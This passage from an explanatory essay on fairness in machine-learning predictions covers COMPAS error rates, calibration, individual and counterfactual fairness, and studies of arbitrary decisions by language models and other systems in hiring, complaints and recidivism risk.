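Robert Long's *Fairness in machine learning* argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. In his example, a teacher grades two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and ten deserve a B. In section 2, ten deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. She gives ten Bs in section 1, two of them by mistake, and 20 in section 2, four of them by mistake, so 80 percent of her Bs are correct in both sections. But the false positive rate, the share of A papers that get a B, is 10 percent in section 1 (two of 20) and 40 percent in section 2 (four of ten).

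Filbert, a student in section 2 whose A paper got a B, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to suffer this error. Long thinks the complaint is unfounded. A B is equally likely to be wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, and without one he can't object that the grading was unfair to his section. If the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which three were wrong, Filbert ought to prefer section 2, even though its false positive rate would still be much higher, at 40 percent against 15.

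This argument may not hold, because the 20 percent risk of error applies to a student when all we know is that he got a B. We also know that Filbert's paper deserved an A, and such papers did much worse in section 2. If that was because they were closer to the borderline, the teacher would have given his paper a B in either section, and Long is right. If it was because she expected less of section 2's students and read their papers more sceptically, he would have been better off in section 1. The false positive rates are the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is true.

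Long's objection to the remedy is harder to answer. When a score is calibrated and base rates differ, an agency can equalise false positive rates only by applying different thresholds to different groups. If a program gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants in Broward County. Some of them would then be refused money that white defendants with the same risk received.

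Long argues that thresholds should depend on the costs of mistakes. If the aim is to minimise expected harm, a court should detain a defendant when the probability of reoffending exceeds

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

If wrongly detaining someone is ten times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. If detention does twice as much damage to members of one group, the threshold for that group should be 20/21, or about 95 percent. Long accepts different thresholds for a similar reason. Base rates don't appear in the formula, so a difference in them is not by itself a reason to change the threshold.

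Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) also starts from the consequences of mistakes but finds more use for error rates. Predictive parity, Northpointe's standard, helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant. Fairness is mostly about what the judge then does, which also depends on the stakes. In one of Hellman's examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby who almost certainly doesn't have rabies, because the disease is fatal if untreated. A court that required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants, but only a balance of probabilities to convict Black ones, would be weighing the same mistakes differently by race.

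Hellman looks for signs of such unequal weighing in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as though someone considered wrongly flagging a Black defendant a less serious mistake than wrongly flagging a white defendant.

Hellman warns that this appearance can mislead. If one police force arrests people at random and another arrests only on strong evidence, the courts will see very different defendants, and the same standard of proof will produce different ratios. In Hedden's coin example, a single rule also produces different ratios, 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate, not as unfairness in itself.

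### Where base rates come from

Such an investigation has to establish why the base rates differ. Sometimes the difference is only in the records, not in people's behavior. In *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case before the US Supreme Court, Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited the higher rate of drunk-driving arrests among young men. Justice Brennan was not persuaded, because police might arrest reckless young men while young women were "chivalrously escorted home".

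Data on reoffending have the same weakness, because they record arrests, not crimes. Suppose that 30 percent of each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 90 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The recorded base rates will be 27 and 18 percent. A score that matches those records will average 0.27 in the first group and 0.18 in the second, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The impossibility theorems then apply to predicting arrests but not to predicting crimes, for which the base rates are equal.

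This is a difficulty for calibration, the only measure that Hedden's case doesn't rule out. The score in this example could be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still exaggerate one group's share of crime. Long accepts that COMPAS is probably miscalibrated in this way if judges read its estimate of rearrest as an estimate of reoffending. Checking the score against arrest records, as Flores and colleagues did, can't show whether it is calibrated for reoffending. Hellman cites a proposal to predict only arrests for serious violent crimes, for which the records are likely to be less skewed.

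Better records don't help when the difference is real and results from injustice. Suppose people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that takes this into account may predict more accurately, but it keeps some people in prison longer partly because somebody wronged them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. The same could happen if a system counted leaving school early as a risk factor and Black defendants had left early more often because their schools were worse. Hellman considers this a reason to hesitate before using such data, but does not say it always forbids using them.

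No comparison of error rates can show whether this has happened. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) illustrates this with two policing tools, one that relies on historical crime data and another on camera footage. If the police concentrate both tools on minority neighbourhoods, both will produce more false positives there. The paper still finds a moral difference between the tools, which seems to remain even if their false positive rates are made equal. It proposes a counterfactual test of what the evidence would be worth if the injustice had never happened.

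If an investigation finds a problem, one remedy is to make the system more accurate. Hellman suggests letting a program use race to decide which other facts to count. Unstable housing, for example, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. A program given a defendant's race could count housing only where it is informative. Many developers assume that American law forbids this, but Hellman disagrees.

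### Predictions and what people do with them

Hedden's conclusion concerns predictions, and whether a lender or a court uses them fairly is a separate question. The philosopher Fabian Beigang also distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of an allocation, meaning who gets a loan or loses their liberty. Fleisher describes an example by Castro that shows why this distinction matters. A court has a limited number of vouchers for anger management counselling and gives them to defendants whom a calibrated system rates at high risk of violence. Men reoffend violently more often, so the false positive rate is higher for men. Men wrongly rated high risk would have a grievance if the ratings sent them to jail, but in this case they receive free counselling.

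*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) extends this criticism to the standard group measures, which compare how favourable decisions are distributed but leave out the consequences. For instance, two groups may have equal loan approval rates even though a refusal is an inconvenience in one group and means eviction in the other.

Separating the two also gives an agency more ways to intervene. Hedden gives the example of a city that wants to charge drivers for using its roads at rush hour. The charge reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. The city could exempt them, but it might do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate score and change its thresholds or penalties. Hedden admits that the people who design a system often can't make such changes. A company that licenses software to the police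 can't reform sentencing, and in some cases the right response is to alter or abandon a predictor that is fair in itself.

Ben Green goes further, arguing that the impossibility arises from looking only at the moment of decision. Once an analyst takes the base rates and the penalties as given, the only choice left is which group bears which mistakes. Green proposes drawing on theories of substantive equality, which consider the social conditions behind a decision as well as the decision procedure. An agency would then ask why one group is arrested more often, and why a high score should lead to jail.

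On the COMPAS figures, cutting the extra custody that follows a flag from a year to a month would shrink the average gap in time held between Black and white defendants who don't reoffend from two and a half months to about six days. Every error rate would stay the same and the theorems would still hold, but their consequences for defendants would be much smaller. Green's approach is less useful to a judge who has to rule on a defendant today under existing law.

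### Requirements and warning signs

Of these measures, calibration is the best candidate for something fairness requires. Hedden says only that fairness "perhaps" requires it, while Long thinks it does once an agency has chosen suitable thresholds. If scores are not calibrated, a judge who treats equal scores alike in effect applies a lower threshold to one group, as could happen to women under COMPAS. If fairness requires calibration and none of the other measures, the argument from impossibility fails, because the theorems rule out combinations of measures, not calibration alone.

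Calibration is not enough to make a score fair. Fleisher discusses a case by Benjamin Eva in which a bank scores loan applicants purely by postcode. Black and white applicants within each postcode default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated by race. But the bank chose this method to keep out Black applicants, who live mostly in poorer areas.

Some philosophers deny that calibration is necessary for fairness, including Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*. Fleisher imagines a city deciding which houses to treat for lead paint. Treatment is cheap and a missed house could poison a child, so the city's program gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 corresponds to a higher risk for them, yet nobody has a reasonable complaint. But a 10 for every house is an instruction to treat them all,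 not an estimate of risk, and the city could keep a separate, calibrated estimate and still treat every house. The example shows that a fair decision need not follow a calibrated score, but it doesn't show that a miscalibrated prediction is fair.

Eva has proposed another measure, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. It catches a fault that calibration can miss. Suppose that in both groups, 60 percent of the applicants a lender scores at 0.9 default, as do 40 percent of those it scores at 0.1. Each score then indicates the same risk in either group. But if 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B get the higher score, the average scores are 0.74 and 0.26, while the base rates are 56 and 44 percent. The average scores therefore differ by 48 points, although the base rates differ by only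 12.

Crespo, Rando and colleagues report in *Reevaluating COMPAS* that COMPAS departs significantly from base rate tracking, although it is calibrated, meaning that each score means about the same for both races. The size of the departure depends on how one converts its scores of 1 to 10 into probabilities.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that base rate tracking also conflicts with equal error rates in all but trivial cases. As in the proof for calibration, let a and b be the average scores of people with and without the outcome. If both averages are the same in two groups with base rates p and q, the groups' average scores differ by (p − q) × (a − b). Base rate tracking requires this difference to equal p − q. Unless the base rates are equal, a − b must be 1, which means perfect prediction.

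The new measure is also weaker than strict calibration, which requires, for example, that 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. A lender could give the worst scores to the safest borrowers in each group and still get the averages right. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024) examines how base rate tracking relates to fairness between individuals.

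These disputes depend heavily on invented cases. Eva describes a car insurer that seems fair to both young and old drivers, even though its scores are not calibrated once drivers are divided by both age and credit rating. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that the insurer is unfair to young drivers because it distinguishes among them without a statistical basis, and warns that intuitions about such simplified cases can mislead when applied to real systems. The warning also applies to Hedden's coin example, which can show that fairness doesn't always require a given statistical criterion, but can't show that a gap in error rates between Black and white defendants involves no unfairness.

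Fleisher proposes treating all of these measures, including calibration, as evidence. A violation is some reason to think a system is unfair, and the strength of that reason depends on what else we know. Unequal error rates between Hedden's two rooms are no cause for concern, because we know exactly how the predictor works and how people got their coins. In Broward County, where arrests may reflect how the police work, the same kind of gap calls for investigation.

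Passing a test is evidence of fairness too, though sometimes very weak evidence. A college could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among white applicants and at random among Black ones. Training a program to be accurate often makes its scores calibrated, even if its designers never considered fairness. A developer who reports only that a score is calibrated has therefore given little evidence that it is fair.

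## Treating like cases alike

Group measures compare averages. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan is more likely to compare herself with a particular man who got one. If their finances are much the same, she will say the bank should have given them the same answer. She is appealing to the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, which is usually traced to Aristotle.

In "Justice and Morality", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that this maxim remains "an empty form" until somebody establishes which similarities and differences count. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. It would be unjust to punish red-haired murderers differently from other murderers, and also unjust to punish the insane in the same way as the sane, but nobody could work out from the maxim alone why sanity matters and hair colour doesn't.

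An official applying a law can look to the law itself to see which similarities between cases matter. Someone criticising the law needs another standard, and sometimes the law's purpose provides one. If a law is meant to relieve poverty, for example, need is obviously relevant. Hart thought that when the purpose doesn't settle which similarities matter, people with different moral outlooks may never agree.

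### A distance between people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the maxim into a mathematical condition, now known as individual fairness. It needs a similarity measure, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between any two people for the purposes of one particular task. A distance of 0 means that they are alike in every relevant respect, and 1 means that they are as different as possible. If M(x) is person x's chance of a favourable decision, the condition for every pair of people is

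|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

In other words, the difference in how a program treats two people may not exceed the distance between them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe apply for the same loan. Ana has paid 95 percent of her past bills on time, Ben 90 percent and Chloe 60 percent. Their incomes are $60,000, $30,000 and $58,000. A bank gives them approval chances of 90, 85 and 60 percent, while a credit union gives them 90, 65 and 88 percent. One way to measure how much two applicants differ is to take the difference in the share of bills they paid on time. Another is to take the difference in their incomes, counting each $1,000 as 0.01.

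| Pair | Distance by payment record | Distance by income | Bank's gap | Credit union's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The same lending decisions can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. If applicants are compared by payment record, the bank is fair and the credit union is unfair to Ben, whose record is almost as good as Ana's. The credit union is fair if they are compared by income, but the bank is then unfair to Chloe.

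The condition covers only half of Hart's principle, because he added that different cases should be treated differently. A lender that gave every applicant a 70 percent chance of a loan would satisfy the condition under any measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues therefore have the program look for the most useful decisions that the condition allows.

Some designers have the program decide partly by lottery to avoid a sharp jump in applicants' chances at a threshold. An ordinary threshold gives an applicant just above it a 100% chance of approval and one just below it no chance, however close the two are. With a lottery, two applicants with identical files have the same chance but may still get different answers.

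A designer who dislikes lotteries can apply the condition to risk scores and leave the threshold unchanged, but this may achieve very little. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) trained a model on the COMPAS data and found that about 22 percent of the similar pairs tested had scores too far apart. Shah then shrank every score towards 0.5 until the gaps were a tenth of their original size. This removed all the violations, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model would have flagged the same people as before.

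### Who decides what counts as similar

Dwork and colleagues hoped the measure would correctly identify who is alike for a given task, but expected it to be society's best approximation in practice. They wanted it to be public and open to revision, and imagined a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. They admitted that justifying the measure was one of the hardest parts of their scheme.

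Deciding which cases are alike is hard because every obvious source for a measure of similarity already contains a judgment about fairness. A measure learned from past decisions repeats whatever was wrong with them. Two borrowers could instead count as alike if they have the same true probability of repaying, but nobody can observe that probability, and injustice may have affected it. Even leaving race out of the comparison needs a defence. Binns points out that two people of different races count as similar only if we omit race, and we can't decide whether to omit it from the principle of consistency alone.

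Researchers have therefore tried asking people which cases are alike. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions. The method assumes that the arbiter is knowledgeable and free of explicit bias. Others have looked for easier questions. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) asks only which people are equally deserving, because experts find it hard to say how different two people are. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) uses questions about three people at a time.

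People still disagree when the questions are easier. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, had 20 Americans who said they had served on juries assess the same 200 defendants. Measures learned from their answers predicted new ratings only slightly better than a plain comparison of the files, but were clearly better at identifying which of two defendants was more like a third. The former jurors also made very different bail decisions at the same perceived level of risk. Some would have granted bail to none of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while one would have granted it to 76.5 percent.

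In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) used people's judgments instead of a measure of similarity. They showed 43 people pairs of defendants and asked whether a fair program would have to treat the two the same, treat one at least as well as the other, or do neither. Participants' views of fairness varied widely, as did the accuracy a program would lose by respecting them. A small fraction of their requirements caused most of the loss, so a program that may ignore a few of them can satisfy the rest while losing fairly little accuracy.

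Shah's ten annotators agreed moderately well on which defendants were similar. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their agreement was 0.55 for one racial group of defendants and 0.51 for the other. Shah then asked how large a gap between similar defendants' scores was acceptable. The typical Black respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a gap of 3.9 percentage points, and the typical white respondent a gap of 6.3. Black and white respondents may not really differ in opinion, because another way of summarising the same answers did not establish a difference, and each panel judged only defendants of its own race.

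Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether race, sex and age belong in the measure of similarity in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*. They showed 234 people pairs of Maryland defendants with very similar criminal histories, one rated low risk and the other high. Participants called the different ratings fair 54 percent of the time when they saw only the criminal histories, and between 54 and 58 percent of the time when they also saw race, sex or age. None of these changes was statistically significant. The paper nonetheless concludes that the measure should consider age and sex and ignore race. For age, it relies on participants' written reasons and on legal arguments, including that American courts scrutinise distinctions by age less strictly than those by race or sex.

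The 54 percent figure raises a difficulty for the whole approach. The defendants in one pair differed mainly in whether they had one previous conviction or two. The researchers treated that difference as trivial in their measure, but many participants may have thought it justified a different rating.

### Why deleting race or sex fails

Many designers try to treat people alike by deleting the protected attribute from the data, but this fails if proxies for it remain. Dwork and colleagues mention a study of Facebook users in which researchers could predict whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own answer would hardly have hidden it. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to certain neighbourhoods, can likewise discriminate by race when an address reveals it. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*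 (2022) adds that even facts that seem reasonable to use, such as how long someone studied or what health care they received, can depend on protected attributes.

Deleting race from the data can also create unfairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a car insurer that can't observe how aggressively people drive but knows that aggressive drivers like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more, though they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than anyone else.

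Suppose a driver's taste for red cars equals his aggressiveness, plus 1 if he belongs to a particular racial group. Two drivers with an aggressiveness of 2, only one of them in the group, then have tastes of 3 and 2. An insurer that knows only their taste in cars will charge the group member more for the same driving. To charge them both the same, the insurer also needs to know their race, the protected attribute, so that it can subtract the extra 1.

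### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues generalise this correction. They begin with a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. For the insurer it is:

race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

A program is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to a different group. Formally, for a person with protected attribute a and other recorded facts x,

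P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ(a) is the program's prediction in the actual world, and Ŷ(a′) is its prediction in a world where the attribute was a′.

The first step is to infer the driver's aggressiveness, the hidden background factor, from what is known about him. He belongs to the group and his taste for red is 3, so his aggressiveness is 2. The next step is to switch his race in the model, which lowers his taste for red to 2. The program then makes a new prediction. A program that relies on taste alone now predicts fewer accidents for him, so it is not counterfactually fair, while one that relies on aggressiveness makes the same prediction as before.

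The test of Rotterdam's welfare model that changed only the entry for children was cruder, because it did not change the other facts that having children might have influenced. Similarly, if a test changed only the insurer's entry for race, the driver's taste for red would stay at 3, and a program that did not use race would pass.

Any program that uses only facts the protected attribute doesn't influence is counterfactually fair, but such facts are scarce. Kusner and colleagues found none when they used a survey of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades. They believed that race and sex had affected admission test scores, earlier grades and law school grades. They assumed that a hidden quantity, the student's knowledge, also influenced all three and was independent of race and sex. They then estimated each student's knowledge and predicted grades from it. The typical error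 was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex.

That is a modest loss of accuracy, but the model is fair only if its causal diagram is right. If some students knew less because racial segregation had put them in worse schools, then race influenced knowledge too, and the model doesn't meet its own definition of fairness. Data can't settle the matter, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and may imply different counterfactuals. Kusner and colleagues accept this and call such models provisional.

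In the insurance and law school models, the hidden factor also has the same distribution in every group. A program that relies on it alone will therefore satisfy demographic parity, but will conflict with calibration whenever base rates differ. Kusner and colleagues accept this conflict, arguing that if race is a cause of the difference in base rates, the program shouldn't try to match the recorded outcome.

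### Whether race or sex can be switched

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), object to causal diagrams because they treat sex as a separate part that can be changed while the rest of the mechanism stays the same. In a diagram of university admissions, for example, sex influences which department a woman applies to, and the department influences whether she gets in. They argue that sex is a social category, and that being steered towards some subjects and away from others is part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, not an effect of some further fact about her. If we take away everything of that sort, it is unclear what is left to change.

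Counterfactual fairness lets other facts change along with race, so it escapes the simplest version of this objection. When the driver's race changes, his taste in cars changes with it. But his background factors stay the same, and the designer has to decide which facts are background. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes them close to ours. A female applicant's male counterpart might be someone raised as a boy from birth, or the same woman with a man's name on her application. A program could treat her fairly by one comparison and unfairly by the other.

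Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Researchers have, for example, changed the race an employer perceives by putting different names on job applications.

This reply works well for discrimination by someone reading a file, but less well for discrimination that shaped the file itself, because changing the name doesn't show what grades or jobs the applicant would have had if they had lived as a member of another race. The two sides still agree more than they seem to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that a debate about fairness has to state its assumptions about how society is structured and what counts as discrimination, and a causal diagram at least makes some of those assumptions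 explicit.

### Individual against group fairness

Individual fairness and demographic parity can conflict. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, here given round numbers, a lender advertises to 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority. Ninety people in the minority and 90 in the majority have weak credit, and everyone else has strong credit. The similarity measure treats two people as alike if both have weak credit or both have strong credit.

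Let p be the chance that someone with strong credit sees the better of two loan offers, and q the chance for someone with weak credit. The average chance is 0.1p + 0.9q in the minority and 0.9p + 0.1q in the majority. The two averages are equal only if p = q, so the lender can satisfy both standards only by ignoring credit.

Giving up demographic parity also carries a risk. A lender hostile to the minority could show everyone with weak credit an advertisement designed to drive them away. If 90 percent of the minority and 10 percent of the majority had weak credit, the lender would drive away most of the minority while treating like cases alike.

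Binns argues that such conflicts come from unstated assumptions about why the groups differ. Suppose that 80 of the 90 minority members with weak credit have it only because bank clerks enforced deadlines on them more strictly. A similarity measure that corrects for this treats those 80 as similar to people with strong credit. Ninety percent of each group then counts as having strong credit, and a lender that shows all of these people the better offer satisfies both standards. If the difference instead comes from choices people are responsible for, the uncorrected measure is appropriate, and so is a group measure such as calibration, which allows unequal outcomes. The conflict appears when someone combines an individual measure suited to free choice with a group measure suited to injustice.

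A majority customer with weak credit may still complain that a minority customer with the same record got a better offer. In Binns's view, this complaint fails unless he disputes the explanation for the difference in credit between the groups. But he could accept that explanation in general and deny that it applies to the minority customer. The same difficulty arises in Binns's college admissions example, where a college may treat a test score of 1500 from one group like a 1600 from the other if adversity lowers the first group's scores by an average of 100 points. An applicant from a wealthy family in the first group gets the same 100 points as one who worked nights through school.

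A finer measure could include family income, but it would still judge each applicant by what is typical of people with the same recorded facts. Binns considers this unavoidable and concludes that individual fairness is group fairness with very small groups. Anyone who insists on the claim to individual treatment that Viganò and colleagues describe has a reason not to use a predictive program at all.

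Binns's argument also requires the designer to work out how much of a difference between groups comes from injustice and how much from choice, because the size of the correction depends on it. Most differences probably come from both, and the shares are seldom easy to determine. The 100 points in the example are an assumption, and a real college would have to defend its figure to the applicants it turned away.

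## When the same case gets different decisions

A lender accused of treating similar applicants differently can usually point to some difference between them, but it cannot do so if its program gives two different answers to the same application. A decision is arbitrary when it changes for no relevant reason. This can happen when someone runs the program again on the same file, when an applicant words the same facts differently, or when the developer happens to choose one of several equally accurate models over another. Each possibility needs its own test, because a program that passes one may fail another.

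### Running the program again

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had four AI models sort 572 CVs. The CVs came from 11 occupations, with one job description and 41 to 65 candidates for each. The models rated every CV on seven criteria, such as skills and experience, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are language models, and the other two, JEV and Laya, are dedicated decision models, which return probabilities instead of text.

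The researchers ran each model seven times on identical CVs. They averaged each candidate's seven scores, picked the five candidates with the highest averages for each job, and counted how many of these 55 people were missing from the top five in an average run.

| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score | Typical variation in its rank | Top-five places that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 4.5 places | 29.6% |
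| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 2.0 places | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.5 points | 0.7 places | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's scores typically moved by less than 1.5 points out of 100, but about ten of the 55 people lost their place on the shortlist in an average run. Small movements matter when several candidates score about the same as the person in fifth place, and the language models' coarser scores also produced more ties at fifth place. A recruiter who ran the model only once would see a single shortlist, with no sign that another run might have produced a different one.

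This noise also makes bias hard to measure. Ul Haq and colleagues added one line to each CV, such as a gender, an ethnicity or a name, and scored it again. When the line described candidates as Asian, half of those on GPT-6 Luna's shortlists fell out of the top five. That figure alone isn't strong evidence of discrimination, because 39 percent fell out when the line described them as white, and about 30 percent of places changed with no line added.

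Noise can also hide real bias. JEV gave CVs marked female 0.12 points more on average than the same CVs marked male, and its scores were stable enough to distinguish this gap from chance. GPT-6 Luna's gap was nearly three times as large, at 0.33 points, but its scores varied too much to tell whether the gap was real. An auditor who finds no significant bias in an unstable model may therefore have missed bias that exists.

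Added lines and plain reruns are only roughly comparable. After adding a line, the researchers rescored only that candidate and kept the other candidates' scores fixed, while a rerun changes everyone's score. That may be why GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists changed less often after an added line (4 to 15 percent) than after a rerun (18 percent).

Laya's perfect repeatability was worth little because its scores were barely better than guesses. In a separate test on 1,759 pairs of CVs and jobs, it scored a suitable pair above an unsuitable one 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 63 to 65 percent for the other models. Its results were also repeatable only if the CV stayed the same. Adding any line, even "Gender: Male", tended to move candidates down a place or two, and between 12 and 24 percent of those on the shortlists dropped off them.

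### Putting the same facts in other words

The way people word a letter to a bank or an agency partly reflects their age and schooling. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) studied how this affects decisions about complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Language models were instructed to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles while keeping every fact. Each style combined one of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and JEV then decided whether the complainant should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy, or money.

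On 1,000 complaints that Priest had set aside for the final test, the systems gave slightly more generous remedies when the complaint was written in the style of an older, college-educated or higher-status person. In every system, the rates of monetary remedies differed by at most 0.5 percentage points between any two groups. But when Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, the systems awarded money for only one of them in 2.6 to 6.3 percent of pairs.

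A system can favor neither writing style on average and still let style change individual decisions, because gains and losses cancel out in the average. Suppose a system reads 100 complaints, each in a formal and an informal version. It pays only the formal version of three complaints and only the informal version of three others. Both styles are paid at the same rate, but the decisions on six of the 100 complaints depend on how the person wrote.

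The percentages look small partly because the systems seldom awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6 percent of versions and made different decisions on the two versions in 3.8 percent of pairs. So if one version of a complaint won money, another version of the same complaint had about a 22 percent chance of winning none.

A system could also show small gaps between groups because its decisions depend little on what people write. To rule this out, Priest changed the facts in 200 complaints. One edit added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and another made the problem the writer's own mistake or something the writer had agreed to. The difference in results between these two edits was 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest gap between styles, depending on the system, so the systems responded to the facts.

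The rewriting models may have changed some facts despite instructions not to. Two other language models checked a sample of the rewritten complaints. One flagged 3.3 percent of them for a change that could affect the decision, and the other flagged 11.7 percent, but they often disagreed about which ones. After Priest removed every version that either model had flagged, GPT-4o-mini's disagreements were still 94 percent as common as before and JEV's were 92 percent as common, although the estimate for JEV is imprecise.

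Priest also broke down the variation in JEV's estimates for different versions of the same complaint. The writer's apparent age, location, education and status consistently explained only about 1.6 percent of it. The choice of model to rewrite the complaint accounted for 47 percent, and another 39 percent came mostly from the particular wording. The order of the answer options and the noise from rerunning JEV made up 12 percent. An audit that only compares groups would miss nearly all of this variation.

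As a remedy, Priest had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. GPT-4o-mini's gap by education shrank by 94 percent and its gap by status by 87 percent, and it still responded to changes in the facts. But JEV's gaps by age and education reversed, so the younger and less educated styles did slightly better. Neither system became measurably more consistent about individual complaints, probably because a standardising rewrite is itself another rewording.

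### Choosing among equally accurate models

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. Suppose a lender tests two models on five past borrowers:

| Borrower | Repaid? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| Eli | Yes | Refuse | Approve |
| Farah | Yes | Approve | Refuse |
| George | No | Refuse | Refuse |
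| Hana | No | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model is right about four of the five, so the lender can't choose between them based on accuracy. But its choice determines whether people like Eli or people like Farah get loans.

Two models with yes-or-no outputs disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Their rate of disagreement can range from zero, if they make all the same mistakes, to the sum of their error rates (40 percent here), if they share none. We can therefore learn little from accuracy alone about how much is left to chance.

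The researchers behind *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* measured this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a given person. If B₁ of 100 models say yes and B₀ say no, self-consistency is

1 − 2B₀B₁/(100 × 99).

Researchers repeatedly drew new training samples from the COMPAS data and used them to train 101 random forests, a common type of model. They measured self-consistency, the chance that two of these models picked at random make the same prediction for a defendant. It is 1 if all the models agree, 0.82 if they split 90 to 10, and just under 0.5 if they split evenly. For about half of the defendants in the test data, self-consistency was below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was around 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which model the developer happened to train.

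Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much more agreement. They used data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison. They built 78 simple scoring formulas of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two formulas gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent. The formulas could have disagreed far more, because they weighted the facts quite differently and formulas of this kind were wrong about roughly a third of people. But they mostly made the same mistakes, and they mostly disagreed about people near the threshold.

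Each model in the COMPAS experiment learned from a different sample of defendants, while Singh and Castillo's formulas all learned from the same releases. Singh and Castillo also required that a worse record never lower anyone's score and kept only formulas with similar error rates across groups, which limited how much the formulas could disagree. Their search found 78 formulas, and equally good ones it missed might disagree more. Arbitrariness also varies with the data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, most people in a widely used census dataset had a self-consistency above 0.9.

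A developer can reduce this kind of arbitrariness but has to measure it for each system. Even in the Catalan case, more than 500 people would have received a different decision from at least one of the 78 formulas.

Multiplicity also affects measurements of group fairness. The gap in error rates between white and non-white defendants varied widely among individual models trained on the COMPAS data, so a researcher who trained only one could find a large gap or almost none. Across many models of one simple type, the average gap in false positive rates was about two percentage points. A gap found in one newly trained model may therefore be due to chance in training. This does not show that COMPAS itself is fair, since ProPublica examined the tool's own scores.

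### Searching for a less discriminatory model

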